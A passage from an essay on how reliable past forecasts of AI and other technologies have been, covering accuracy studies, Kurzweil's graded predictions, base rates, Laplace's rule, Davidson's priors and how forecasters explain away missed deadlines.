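Mullins also found that forecasts extending numerical trends did better than those relying on expert opinion, succeeding 49% of the time compared with 17%. Random guessing would have succeeded 21% of the time. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but she tested only whether each did significantly worse than guessing. The expert forecasts did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of them came from one 1964 RAND study, so they are poor evidence about experts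 in general. But Wise also found that technical expertise made little difference, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament even the median forecast did not beat a simple extension of the trend.

Experts may be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting dates. *Futurism's Track Record*, which is not based on a systematic survey, gives the similar impression that past futurists judged well what would become possible but often expected it too soon. Simon's chess forecast was also right about the event but too early.

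Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later. But researchers can measure a timing error only once the event has happened, as it had for 236 of Mullins's 423 forecasts. The calculation would leave out a 1960 promise of machines that can do any human work by 1980, however overdue it is. The finding therefore doesn't show that someone who names a year for AGI is as likely to be too late as too early. Among the expert forecasts, the events that happened came six years early on average, which makes the experts look cautious, but only 19 of their 58 predicted events had happened.

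The studies disagree about whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that success fell sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins found almost no difference between ten-year forecasts and those of more than twenty years. The 30% rule may understate the decline, because it gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window.

Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. The other four studies did not test this, but Hinton's advice about radiologists is a recent example of misjudging a technology's effects. If the finding holds for AI, forecasts of transformative AI should be less reliable than forecasts of what AI systems can do, because "transformative" refers to AI's effect on society.

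### How accurate is Ray Kurzweil?

A forecaster's score can depend as much on who grades the forecasts as on the forecasts themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and at least four people or groups have since graded them.

| Marker | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
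| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Dan Luu, a software engineer | 59, from a list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil had a reason to mark his own predictions generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he co-founded a business that relied on his reputation for foresight and charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course on fast-changing technologies. Stuart Armstrong recruited the nine volunteers, and Malo Bourgon set up the second group separately. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports both groups' results for 2009. Armstrong later recruited the 34 volunteers. The volunteers' percentages include predictions they called "weakly true".

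Markers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this in two, and one volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, for a score of 50%. As a single prediction, it would score 0%.

The same votes can produce very different scores, depending on how they are counted. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the volunteers' ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "undecided", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Counting both "true" and "weakly true" gives Kurzweil a score of 24%, which rises to 26% without the undecided votes and falls to 12% if only "true" counts. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, rounded to the nearest grade and found that only three of the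 105 predictions, or 3%, were "true".

Luu's method is harsh because a prediction gets the top grade only if nearly all the volunteers agree that it is true. If two thirds call it true and the rest cannot decide, it averages 1.67 on a scale where 1 is true, and fails to get the top grade. But averaging also reduces the number of predictions graded as clearly false. Only 32 of the 105 (30%) were, although more than half of the votes were "false".

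Everyone but Kurzweil rated his accuracy below 50%, and the volunteers thought his twenty-year predictions were clearly worse than his ten-year ones. Many of his failed predictions were about virtual reality. In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that several of his software predictions, such as live captions and everyday machine translation, had come true only in the previous few years, while there was still no sign of the carbon-nanotube chips he expected. His best-known forecast, of human-level AI by 2029, is not due yet.

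### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

In 2022, Luu and Holden Karnofsky reached opposite conclusions about the accuracy of futurists in general. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky had a research firm score the predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, whom he picked because they were famous for their stories, not for their accuracy. Isaac Asimov got 44% of his long-range predictions right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also wrongly predicted cars that hovered a foot or two above the road.

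Luu tried to score the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. Most had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far ahead to check. Among those Luu could score properly, Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu attributed the low scores to a shallow grasp of the technologies, a habit of applying one big idea to everything, and a failure to study past mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge, who kept to his own field and mostly looked five to ten years ahead, got about half of his predictions right.

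One of Luu's complaints was that Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his percentages. Counting these as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. These scores are still several times Luu's figures, so most of the gap must come from which people each chose and how strictly each read the predictions. Luu would not have scored some of the statements that raised the science-fiction writers' percentages, such as a remark that pollution would become more apparent.

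Neither side could say what a good score would be, because that depends on how hard the predictions were. Heinlein got some of his marks for predicting that nobody would invent time travel. Of the 17 predictions of his that the firm considered difficult, he got one right, while Asimov got 10 out of 21 and Clarke 14 out of 24. I. J. Good or Herbert Simon would have had a much better percentage if they had also made easy predictions, such as that computers would get cheaper.

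They disagreed mainly about AI. Karnofsky argued that if writers guessing off the cuff could be right about half the time, people should take seriously the forecasts of transformative AI that researchers had spent thousands of hours on. Luu replied that the hours do not help if the answer depends on a guess. In one model Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and Luu thought the model's estimate of that price drop was poorly supported. This is a good reason to distrust the model's exact figure, but it does not refute Karnofsky's argument, because even a 34% chance of something so important would deserve serious attention.

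### Fusion, flight or computing?

To use any of these records as a base rate for AI, a forecaster has to decide which past technologies AI resembles. Someone who predicted every ten years from 1955 to 2005 that commercial fusion power would arrive within twenty years would have been wrong all six times. The same prediction about powered flight, made every ten years from 1845 to 1895, would have been right two times out of six, or 33%. The first four predictions would have failed, but those of 1885 and 1895 would have succeeded because the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The 1845 start comes soon after William Henson patented a steam-powered aeroplane. Counting from George Cayley's aeroplane design of 1799 would add four more failures and cut the success rate to 20%.

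For computing, the table uses Albright's 80%, which is somewhat generous because Kahn and Wiener allowed 33 years for their forecasts to come true. It starts fusion at 5% because fusion's record doesn't justify a zero chance. The last column assumes that the recent progress in AI is four times as likely if human-level AI will arrive within twenty years as if it won't. The 5% and the factor of four are invented for illustration.

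| AI is like | Base rate | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 5% | 17% |
| Powered flight | 33% | 67% |
| Computing | 80% | 94% |

Three people could therefore agree about recent progress and still disagree about whether human-level AI is likely. Someone who gave the three classes equal weight would start at a probability of 39% and end at 72%.

Research on both fusion and AI began in earnest in the 1950s. Both fields had proof from nature that their goal was possible, in the Sun and the human brain, and both attracted early promises. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories using cheap thermonuclear power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. A fusion plant has little commercial use until it produces more electricity than it consumes, whereas AI has attracted more than a billion users while still falling short of people at many tasks. AI developers can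 therefore raise money for further work before they reach their final goal.

**Flight.** Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but inventors failed for a century before light petrol engines gave them enough power. Neural networks similarly did poorly for decades until researchers had fast enough chips and enough data. A sceptic who cited the century of failure in 1902 as evidence that flight would never work would have been proved wrong within two years. But it is easier to tell whether a machine has flown than whether it has general intelligence, which experts may dispute for years. Flight also comes to mind as a comparison because we know it succeeded.

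AI runs on computers, and its developers measure its progress constantly, but the failed promises of the 1950s and 1960s were also forecasts about computers. No one can tell from a trend in the price of computing what people will do with it. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them.

Computing is the best reference class for forecasting AI's measured abilities over the next few years. The comparison is stronger than it was in 1967 because forecasters can now extend trends in the tasks AI completes as well as in chip speed. For AGI, a mixture of the three reference classes is easier to defend than any one of them. Applying the same correction for optimism or pessimism to every technology instead of using this mixture wouldn't work, since participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress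 in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon removal.

### Famous failures and famous successes

People often argue about AI by listing earlier forecasters who were embarrassingly wrong. Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. His remark is famous because the iPhone succeeded. Hardly anyone remembers the people who correctly doubted that humans would be hibernating for months at a time by 2000.

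Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies and 20 succeed. Sceptics dismiss 90 of the 100, including 18 of the successes, so they are right about 72 of the 90, or 80%. But a writer who collects sceptical remarks about technologies that later succeeded will find only the 18 mistakes. Another writer could make enthusiasts look just as unreliable by collecting their remarks about the 80 failures. Neither list gives a base rate, because each leaves out the cases in which the same people were right.

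The more careful comparisons have some of the same problems. Luu took the futurists from an existing list but chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. Mullins could check only 57% of the usable forecasts, and the rest may well differ from those.

Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that their study counts predictions that failed but not technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. A forecaster who promised one machine that never worked and overlooked ten that did would be counted wrong only once. Such studies are therefore better for identifying people who expected too much than people who expected too little, and many of the worst errors about AI since 2022 have come from expecting too little.

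## How much should a missed deadline lower confidence?

A missed deadline should lower confidence both that the technology will come and that the person who predicted the date is worth listening to. It can be strong evidence against the forecaster but only weak evidence that the technology won't come.

A hypothetical researcher, Ruth, estimates in 1960 that human-level machines have a 70% chance of arriving by 1980, a 25% chance of arriving later and a 5% chance of never arriving. When 1980 passes without them, she rules out the first possibility and scales up the other two to total 100%. Her belief that such machines will eventually arrive falls from 95% to 83% (25 ÷ 30). Her colleague Paul also gave 70% for 1980 but split the other 30% evenly between "later" and "never", so his belief falls from 85% to 50%. Paul's belief falls further because he thought "never" was as likely as "later"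 if the 1980 date proved wrong. Hardly any early forecasters wrote down what they expected if their dates proved wrong.

### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how confidence should change during a search that keeps failing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a letter is in your desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open seven and don't find it. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and that it is in the next drawer?

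The answer is easier to see if you imagine ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. After seven empty drawers, three places remain: one drawer you can open and two you can't. The chance that the letter is in a drawer you can open has fallen from 80% to 33%. The chance that it is in the very next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. For *n* drawers, a starting chance *L* and *i* empty drawers so far:

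chance that the letter is in the desk = *L*(*n* − *i*) ÷ (*n* − *iL*)  
chance that it is in the next drawer = *L* ÷ (*n* − *iL*)

Most people find this hard. Of 61 students who answered questions about the desk or a similar problem about waiting for a bus, only 12 realised that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises. None of them got all the figures right. Many held one number fixed, like the student who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Someone whose confidence in AI stays the same after every missed deadline makes the same mistake. Drawing the two locked drawers helped a third of a later group solve the desk problem, but none of them could then solve the bus problem.

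*Hope Function* notes that the same arithmetic applies to checking every year whether anyone has built AI, and that it answers some of the scoffing at old forecasts. Suppose someone in 1956 gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving within a century and spread that chance evenly, at 0.9% a year. The other 10% covered arrival after 2056 and no arrival at all. By 2026, seventy years without success have eliminated 63 of the 90 percentage points, leaving 27 for the years before 2056 and 10 for later or never. The chance of arrival by 2056 is now 27 ÷ 37, or 73%, and the chance for the next year is 0.9 ÷ 37, or 2.4%.

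So seventy failures in a row lower this person's confidence by only 17 percentage points, and they nearly triple the chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year. But on the same assumptions, if it still hasn't arrived, the chance of it arriving by 2056 should drop below 50% in about 2045, and to 8% with one year left.

By the same arithmetic, early failures can't lower the confidence of someone who starts out certain. In one of the chapter's examples, Sherlock Holmes is sure that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. If he gives this a probability of 100%, he will still give it 100% after smashing five empty ones. Similarly, someone who is certain that AI will arrive by 2056 will stay certain until 2056, even if it hasn't arrived.

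### A different prior reverses the lesson

The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises because the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and picks one at random each time. After seven failed attempts, the chance that her letter is in the desk has fallen only to 61%, but the chance of finding it on the next attempt has also fallen, from 10% to 7.6%.

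The equivalent for AI is a constant yearly chance. Suppose someone in 1956 thinks there is a 90% chance that human-level AI is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that it arrives in any given year, with no end date. The chance of it arriving in the first year is again 0.9%, but seventy years later the two people disagree widely.

| | Evenly spread over 1956–2056 | 1% a year if possible |
|---|---|---|
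| Chance for the next year, judged in 1956 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Chance for the next year, judged in 2026 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Arrival by 2056, judged in 1956 | 90% | 57% |
| Arrival by 2056, judged in 2026 | 73% | 21% |

Both people have seen the same seventy years without human-level AI. Neither prior describes research very well. The first assumes that scientists are working through a finite list of possibilities and will probably finish it by 2056, which nobody had good reason to believe in 1956. The second assumes that scientists learn nothing from failure and that their tools never improve. But researchers abandoned methods that did not work, and computers became vastly more powerful, so a year of research in the 2020s was far more likely to succeed than a year on a machine with nine kilobytes of memory. A prior that allowed for this would put more probability in later years, so the early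 failures would count for even less.

### Laplace's rule and its defects

A forecaster who has no idea which prior to use might turn to a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be of the next sunrise if they knew only that the sun had risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes:

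chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

After seventy years without human-level AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 72 chance, or 1.4%, that it arrives in the next year. Repeating the calculation for each year gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2056 and a 50% chance within 71 years. The rule predicts that whatever has gone on for some time will last about as long again.

The rule's worst defect is that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before there have been any failures. Applied in 1956, it would have given human-level AI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in the year after it went up. People know in advance that ambitious research is slow and that most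 buildings stay standing, but the rule doesn't account for this. The resulting error shrinks as failures accumulate but doesn't vanish.

The answer also changes with the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives an earthquake in the next decade a 33% chance, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. To remove this discrepancy, Sevilla and Erdil replace the rule with a formula for continuous time. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing will happen in the next *t* years is *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*). For AI this again gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2056, because after seventy years the choice of unit hardly matters. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their formula still makes early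 success look too likely when there was good reason beforehand to expect a long wait.

The estimate also depends on which year is counted as the first trial. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 leaves only 26 failures, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 28 chance of success in the next year.

### Counting effort instead of years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to keep the simplicity of Laplace's rule while fixing the first-year problem. He imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what this person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

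Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-year chance based on other ambitious projects. In the simplest form of his method, if that chance is 1 in *N*, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. One of his comparisons was a list of eleven major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. The table applies the formula through 2026.

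| Chance in the first year | Chance for the next year after 70 failures | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 2.7% |

Seventy years without AGI should barely surprise someone who always thought it would be very hard. If the chance of achieving it had been 10% a year, the chance of seventy straight years of failure would have been 1 in 1,600. At 1% a year it would have been 49%, and at 0.1%, 93%. The long wait therefore rules out the view that AGI was easy, but it barely distinguishes between "hard" and "extremely hard". Davidson also let the isolated person start with a 20% suspicion that AGI was impossible, and with his central estimate, the failures up to 2020 raised that suspicion only to 23%.

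A sceptic can still reasonably give a very low probability, but it has to come mainly from a belief that the problem was always likely to take centuries. The sceptic should argue for that belief directly instead of pointing to the missed deadlines.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since a few dozen people worked on AI in the late 1950s and many thousands do now. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Every doubling of computing power contains about 70 trials, so a decade with ten doublings counts as much as a century with one doubling per decade. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining these, and allowing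 for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, objects that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense here and that the result is useless. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but Davidson tested a version of the model in which early success is nearly impossible because researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The objection therefore weakens the method's estimates for the 1950s more than its estimates for today.

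The method has a bigger limitation, which Davidson acknowledges: it ignores all evidence about how close AI has come. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025 either, the chance for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. A person isolated from that evidence should therefore have become more doubtful during the years when language models learned to write software and prove theorems. For anyone who can see those results, the figures in the table are only starting points. A 7.5% chance is odds of about 1 to 12, so it would rise to about 50% with evidence twelve times as likely if AGI is coming within thirty years as if it isn't. People can disagree about whether the progress since 2021 is evidence that strong, but that question now matters far more than the number of years since 1956.

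### Judging the forecaster

Missed deadlines are much better evidence about the people who set them than about the technology. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed, with deadlines that are met 70% of the time, or a guesser, with deadlines that are met 20% of the time. One miss lowers the chance that the forecaster is well informed from 50% to 27%, and three misses lower it to 5%. That is enough to justify ignoring the forecaster's next deadline, whereas the person who gave AI a 90% chance over a century lost only 17 points of confidence in the technology after seventy years.

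A forecaster's next promise should change our confidence according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he would make the promise if it were true divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false. If an executive announces every January that AGI is two years away, whether his engineers are close or stuck, the ratio is 1. Someone who put the chance of AGI within two years at 30% before the announcement should still put it at 30% afterwards. A second executive makes the announcement in 90% of the years when AGI really is that close and in 45% of the years when it isn't. Her ratio is 2, so her announcement should raise the 30% to 46%. Her silence would be stronger evidence, lowering the 30% to 7%.

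A forecaster who says "soon" whatever happens gives us no information, but the claim may still be true. Someone's claim should lower our confidence in it only if they are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, and few forecasters are that reliably wrong. Elon Musk's deadlines for self-driving cars were very poor guides to timing, but Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars while he was still missing those deadlines.

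Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf is usually told as a warning to liars, but the villagers also made a mistake. They acted as if the boy's unreliability made the hill safe. Suppose a wolf comes on one night in twenty and the boy cries "wolf" every night. His cry carries no information, so the villagers are right to ignore it. But the chance of a wolf is still one in twenty each night. If losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad as walking up the hill, they should go anyway or find a better lookout.

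If a forecast is someone's only reason for believing a claim, learning that the forecaster is unreliable should return them to what they believed before they heard it. Someone in 1970 who expected human-level machines only because Simon and Minsky did should therefore have gone back to their earlier opinion when the forecasts began to fail. By 2026, there is other evidence. METR and Epoch AI publish test results, and readers can check what AI models do without trusting any company's announcements.

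### Can the belief be wrong?

Critics of the AI companies argue that if believers can always replace a failed date with a new one, no observation could prove them wrong. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes firms that constantly claim AGI is months or weeks away and use the claim to sway other debates.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory counts as science only if someone can specify an observation that would refute it. "AGI by 1980" passes this test, and it was refuted when 1980 ended without AGI. "AGI will come some day" fails because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. "AGI will never come" passes because a single machine would refute it. Popper's test sorts individual statements well enough, but the complaint about belief in AGI is about people who hold a series of refutable beliefs, one after another, and never give up what those beliefs have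 in common.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher in Popper's department, thought scientists often behave this way and are often right to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he judged a whole series of theories together, which he called a research programme. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers kept the theory even though they could not detect this shift until 1838, when they had better instruments, nearly three centuries after he published. They also kept Newton's theory for decades although Mercury's orbit did not fit it, and in that case the theory was wrong. Lakatos thought they had still been right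 to keep it until Einstein offered something better.

Lakatos judged adjustments to a programme by what they achieve. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions only explain away what has already gone wrong, or if their predictions keep failing. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, Marxists offered explanations for both, but in Lakatos's view these never led to a successful new prediction.

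In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus (1992) applied this standard to the attempt to build intelligence out of facts and rules. The programme had impressive early results in small artificial worlds, then stalled when researchers tried to give programs the common sense of a four-year-old. For example, the more facts a program had, the longer it took to find the relevant one, whereas people who know more about a situation find it easier to recall what matters. Dreyfus called the programme degenerating, though he accepted that no one had proved it impossible. Doug Lenat, who was still entering everyday knowledge into Cyc by hand, replied in a television documentary that his project had a 60% chance of success. He explained earlier failures by saying that nobody had tried hard enough, which protected the hard core. But he also made a prediction that could fail, which was that Cyc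 would reach a point where it could learn the rest by reading, and neural networks reached that point instead.

Belief in transformative AI could outlast the failure of rule-based methods because it was broader than any one research programme, and supporters of neural networks shared it. The drawer example shows how much that failure should have lowered confidence. Suppose someone gave rule-based methods a 50% chance of leading to human-level AI, other methods a 40% chance and no method a 10% chance. Once rule-based methods are ruled out, other methods hold 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so belief in eventual success should fall from 90% to 80%, and it would be irrational either to stay at 90% or to give up.

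### What would have counted against it in 1975, 2000 and 2026?

In 1975, programs that could discuss coloured blocks could not cope with children's stories. This was good evidence against building AI from rules and against predictions that transformative AI would arrive soon, but poor evidence about the longer term, because computers were far less powerful than they later became. Evidence that computers were about to stop getting cheaper, or that the brain depends on something no computer can imitate, would have counted against the long-term belief, but no such evidence appeared.

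Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around 2000. Anyone who had blamed earlier failures on slow machines then had to expect improvement, and another 25 years without progress in vision or language would have been strong evidence against their view. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted believers' early assumption that a chess champion would be close to general intelligence, since the program could only play chess. But the prediction that faster machines and more data would bring progress came true after 2012, first in vision and then in language.

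Believers in 2026 can no longer blame small computers or a shortage of money, so a failure now would be more telling than one in 1975. Several observations would count against them:

- METR's time horizons stay flat for two years while companies go on increasing the computing power they use.
- AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index sticks at around 40%.
- AI does nearly all office work for ten years and the economy grows no faster than before.

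The third would be compatible with AGI but would count strongly against transformative AI. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. If she thinks a two-year stall has a 10% chance of occurring if transformative AI will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't, a stall should lower her 60% to 27%.

Changing definitions could spoil any of these tests. *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic* applies Lakatos's standard to the field and treats the drift in what "AGI" means as the main evidence that it is degenerating. That criticism is fair when the definition is loosened until existing systems meet it, since this would rescue a failing forecast. But tightening the definition after machines have met the old one makes a forecast harder to fulfil, so it can protect sceptics but not believers. Apart from definitions, the record since 2020 looks more progressive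 than degenerating. People who expected larger models to keep improving made specific predictions about mathematics and programming that most informed people thought unlikely, and many of them came true, some early. Their predictions about how soon AI would change ordinary work have done much worse.

A serious weakness of Lakatos's standard is that it can show that a belief is doing badly, but not when to abandon it. He allowed that a degenerating programme may recover, as neural networks did after decades of neglect. Probabilities are a better guide because they can fall gradually.

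### When is it rational to persist?

It is rational to keep expecting transformative AI after a failed forecast if the believer had already given a real probability to a later arrival before the date passed, since inventing one afterwards is cheating. The reasons for the belief must also hold up without relying on the word of the people who got the date wrong. The explanation for the delay should lead to new predictions that could fail, and some of them should succeed. Finally, the believer must lower their confidence by as much as the miss requires, even if that is only a few points.

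Believers in rule-based AI had failed to meet the third condition by about 1990. People who expect transformative AI from neural networks meet it today, but many of them have never written down enough probabilities for anyone to check whether they meet the first or last condition.

Continuing research takes less confidence than continuing to believe it will succeed. A man trying keys in the dark may think he has probably brought the wrong bunch and still be right to try the next one, because it takes a second and the door might open. A government or company can likewise fund a method it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough, but the value of success doesn't justify promising a date for it.

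*AI 2027* had treated 2027 only as the most likely single year for a superhuman AI researcher to arrive, but in their November 2026 update the AI Futures Project's forecasters all considered arrival in 2027 likely. Imagine a reader who agrees, giving it a 60% chance in 2027, a 37% chance later and a 3% chance of never happening. If 2028 begins without one, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, her belief that it will come eventually should fall from 97% to about 93%, but her trust in whoever persuaded her of the date should fall much further.

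## Do believers and doubters explain away their failed predictions?

People who still expect transformative AI after a predicted date has passed may have good reasons, or they may have looked for reasons because the belief would be painful to give up. People who said AI could never do a task, and then saw it succeed, face the same temptation. Other people see only the conclusion, so they can't tell which kind of reasoning led to it.

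### Motivated reasoning and honest error

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and found that people can't believe whatever they like. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her good marks more easily than her bad ones. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different marks if she had wanted a different conclusion.

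Strong evidence can still force people to accept conclusions they dislike, so wishes should distort beliefs most where the evidence is ambiguous. They can therefore affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive more than opinions about whether AI can pass a particular exam.

Honest error can look the same as motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people in every experiment then offered as proof of motivated reasoning might have reached flattering conclusions only because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible. An AI researcher whose programs have improved every year for a decade may likewise expect too much of the next one without wanting any particular result. To show that a wish caused an error, an experimenter has to change what people want while keeping what they know the same. No one can do that for Herbert Simon in 1957, so his overconfidence is not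 evidence of motivated reasoning.

People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In the experiments Kunda describes, this expectation reduced several common biases, but only if people had it before they saw the evidence. In one study, however, people who expected to justify their predictions were more likely to moderate them in response to irrelevant information.

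### Tetlock's list of excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when their forecasts fail. Over many years he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 people who analysed politics and economics for a living, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. They were overconfident, and events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time, he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

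For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked the experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. With Bayes' rule, he could calculate from those answers how much the outcome should change each expert's confidence in their view. Once he knew the outcome, he asked them again how confident they were. Experts who had been right generally became more confident, as their earlier answers implied they should. Those who had been wrong lost much less confidence than their earlier answers implied they should, and were more likely to agree with statements that excused the failure.

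Several of these excuses also appear in the history of AI.

Some forecasters defend a failed prediction by saying they were wrong only about the timing. Geoffrey Hinton said this about radiologists, and Elon Musk says it about self-driving cars when he insists that he delivers in the end. This defense is sometimes true. Simon could have made it about his chess prediction, which came true thirty years late.

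Some forecasters defend a failed prediction by saying that it almost came true. In February 2018, after missing his deadline for a hands-free drive across the United States, Musk told investors that Tesla could have done it, but only with software specialised for that route. Dario Amodei made a milder version of this defence when he said his forecast about AI-written code had come true at Anthropic and some other companies.

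One way to explain away a failed prediction is to say that its conditions weren't met. Doug Lenat said earlier attempts to give computers common sense failed because nobody had tried hard enough. Musk points to regulators. The AI Futures Project, however, said in advance that its 2027 forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down, so readers can check whether that condition held.

Experts who had been wrong about the Iraq War told Tetlock that "it was the right mistake to make," according to the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007). This defense suits people who warn of danger, because an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than failing to warn of a real danger. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Nine months later it released the model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, but still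 presented the delay as a useful precedent for more powerful models.

One group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold and low chances of three other results, and all four came true. Bad luck could explain one such miss, but it is a poor explanation for four unless it includes having misjudged language models as a whole.

Any of these excuses may be correct in a particular case, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them so unevenly. Experts often said they had almost been right when their forecasts failed, but rarely said they had almost been wrong when their forecasts succeeded. Forecasters who blame bad timing for a failed prediction should also be willing to say when a successful one was due to luck.

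### The flying saucers that never came

The most famous account of people explaining away a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages warning that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

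On the night of 20 December the group waited for a saucer that did not arrive. Early the next morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts, and their faith was stronger than before.

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. They reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, had lost his job for promoting the prophecy. He told Riecken that night, "I can't afford to doubt." Admitting he had been wrong wouldn't get his job back, but he could reinterpret the failure, and each new convert would make the reinterpretation easier to believe.

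This story is unreliable, though it is easy to apply to an AI researcher who devotes a career to a prediction, sees the date pass, and announces a new date just as confidently.

### What the archive showed

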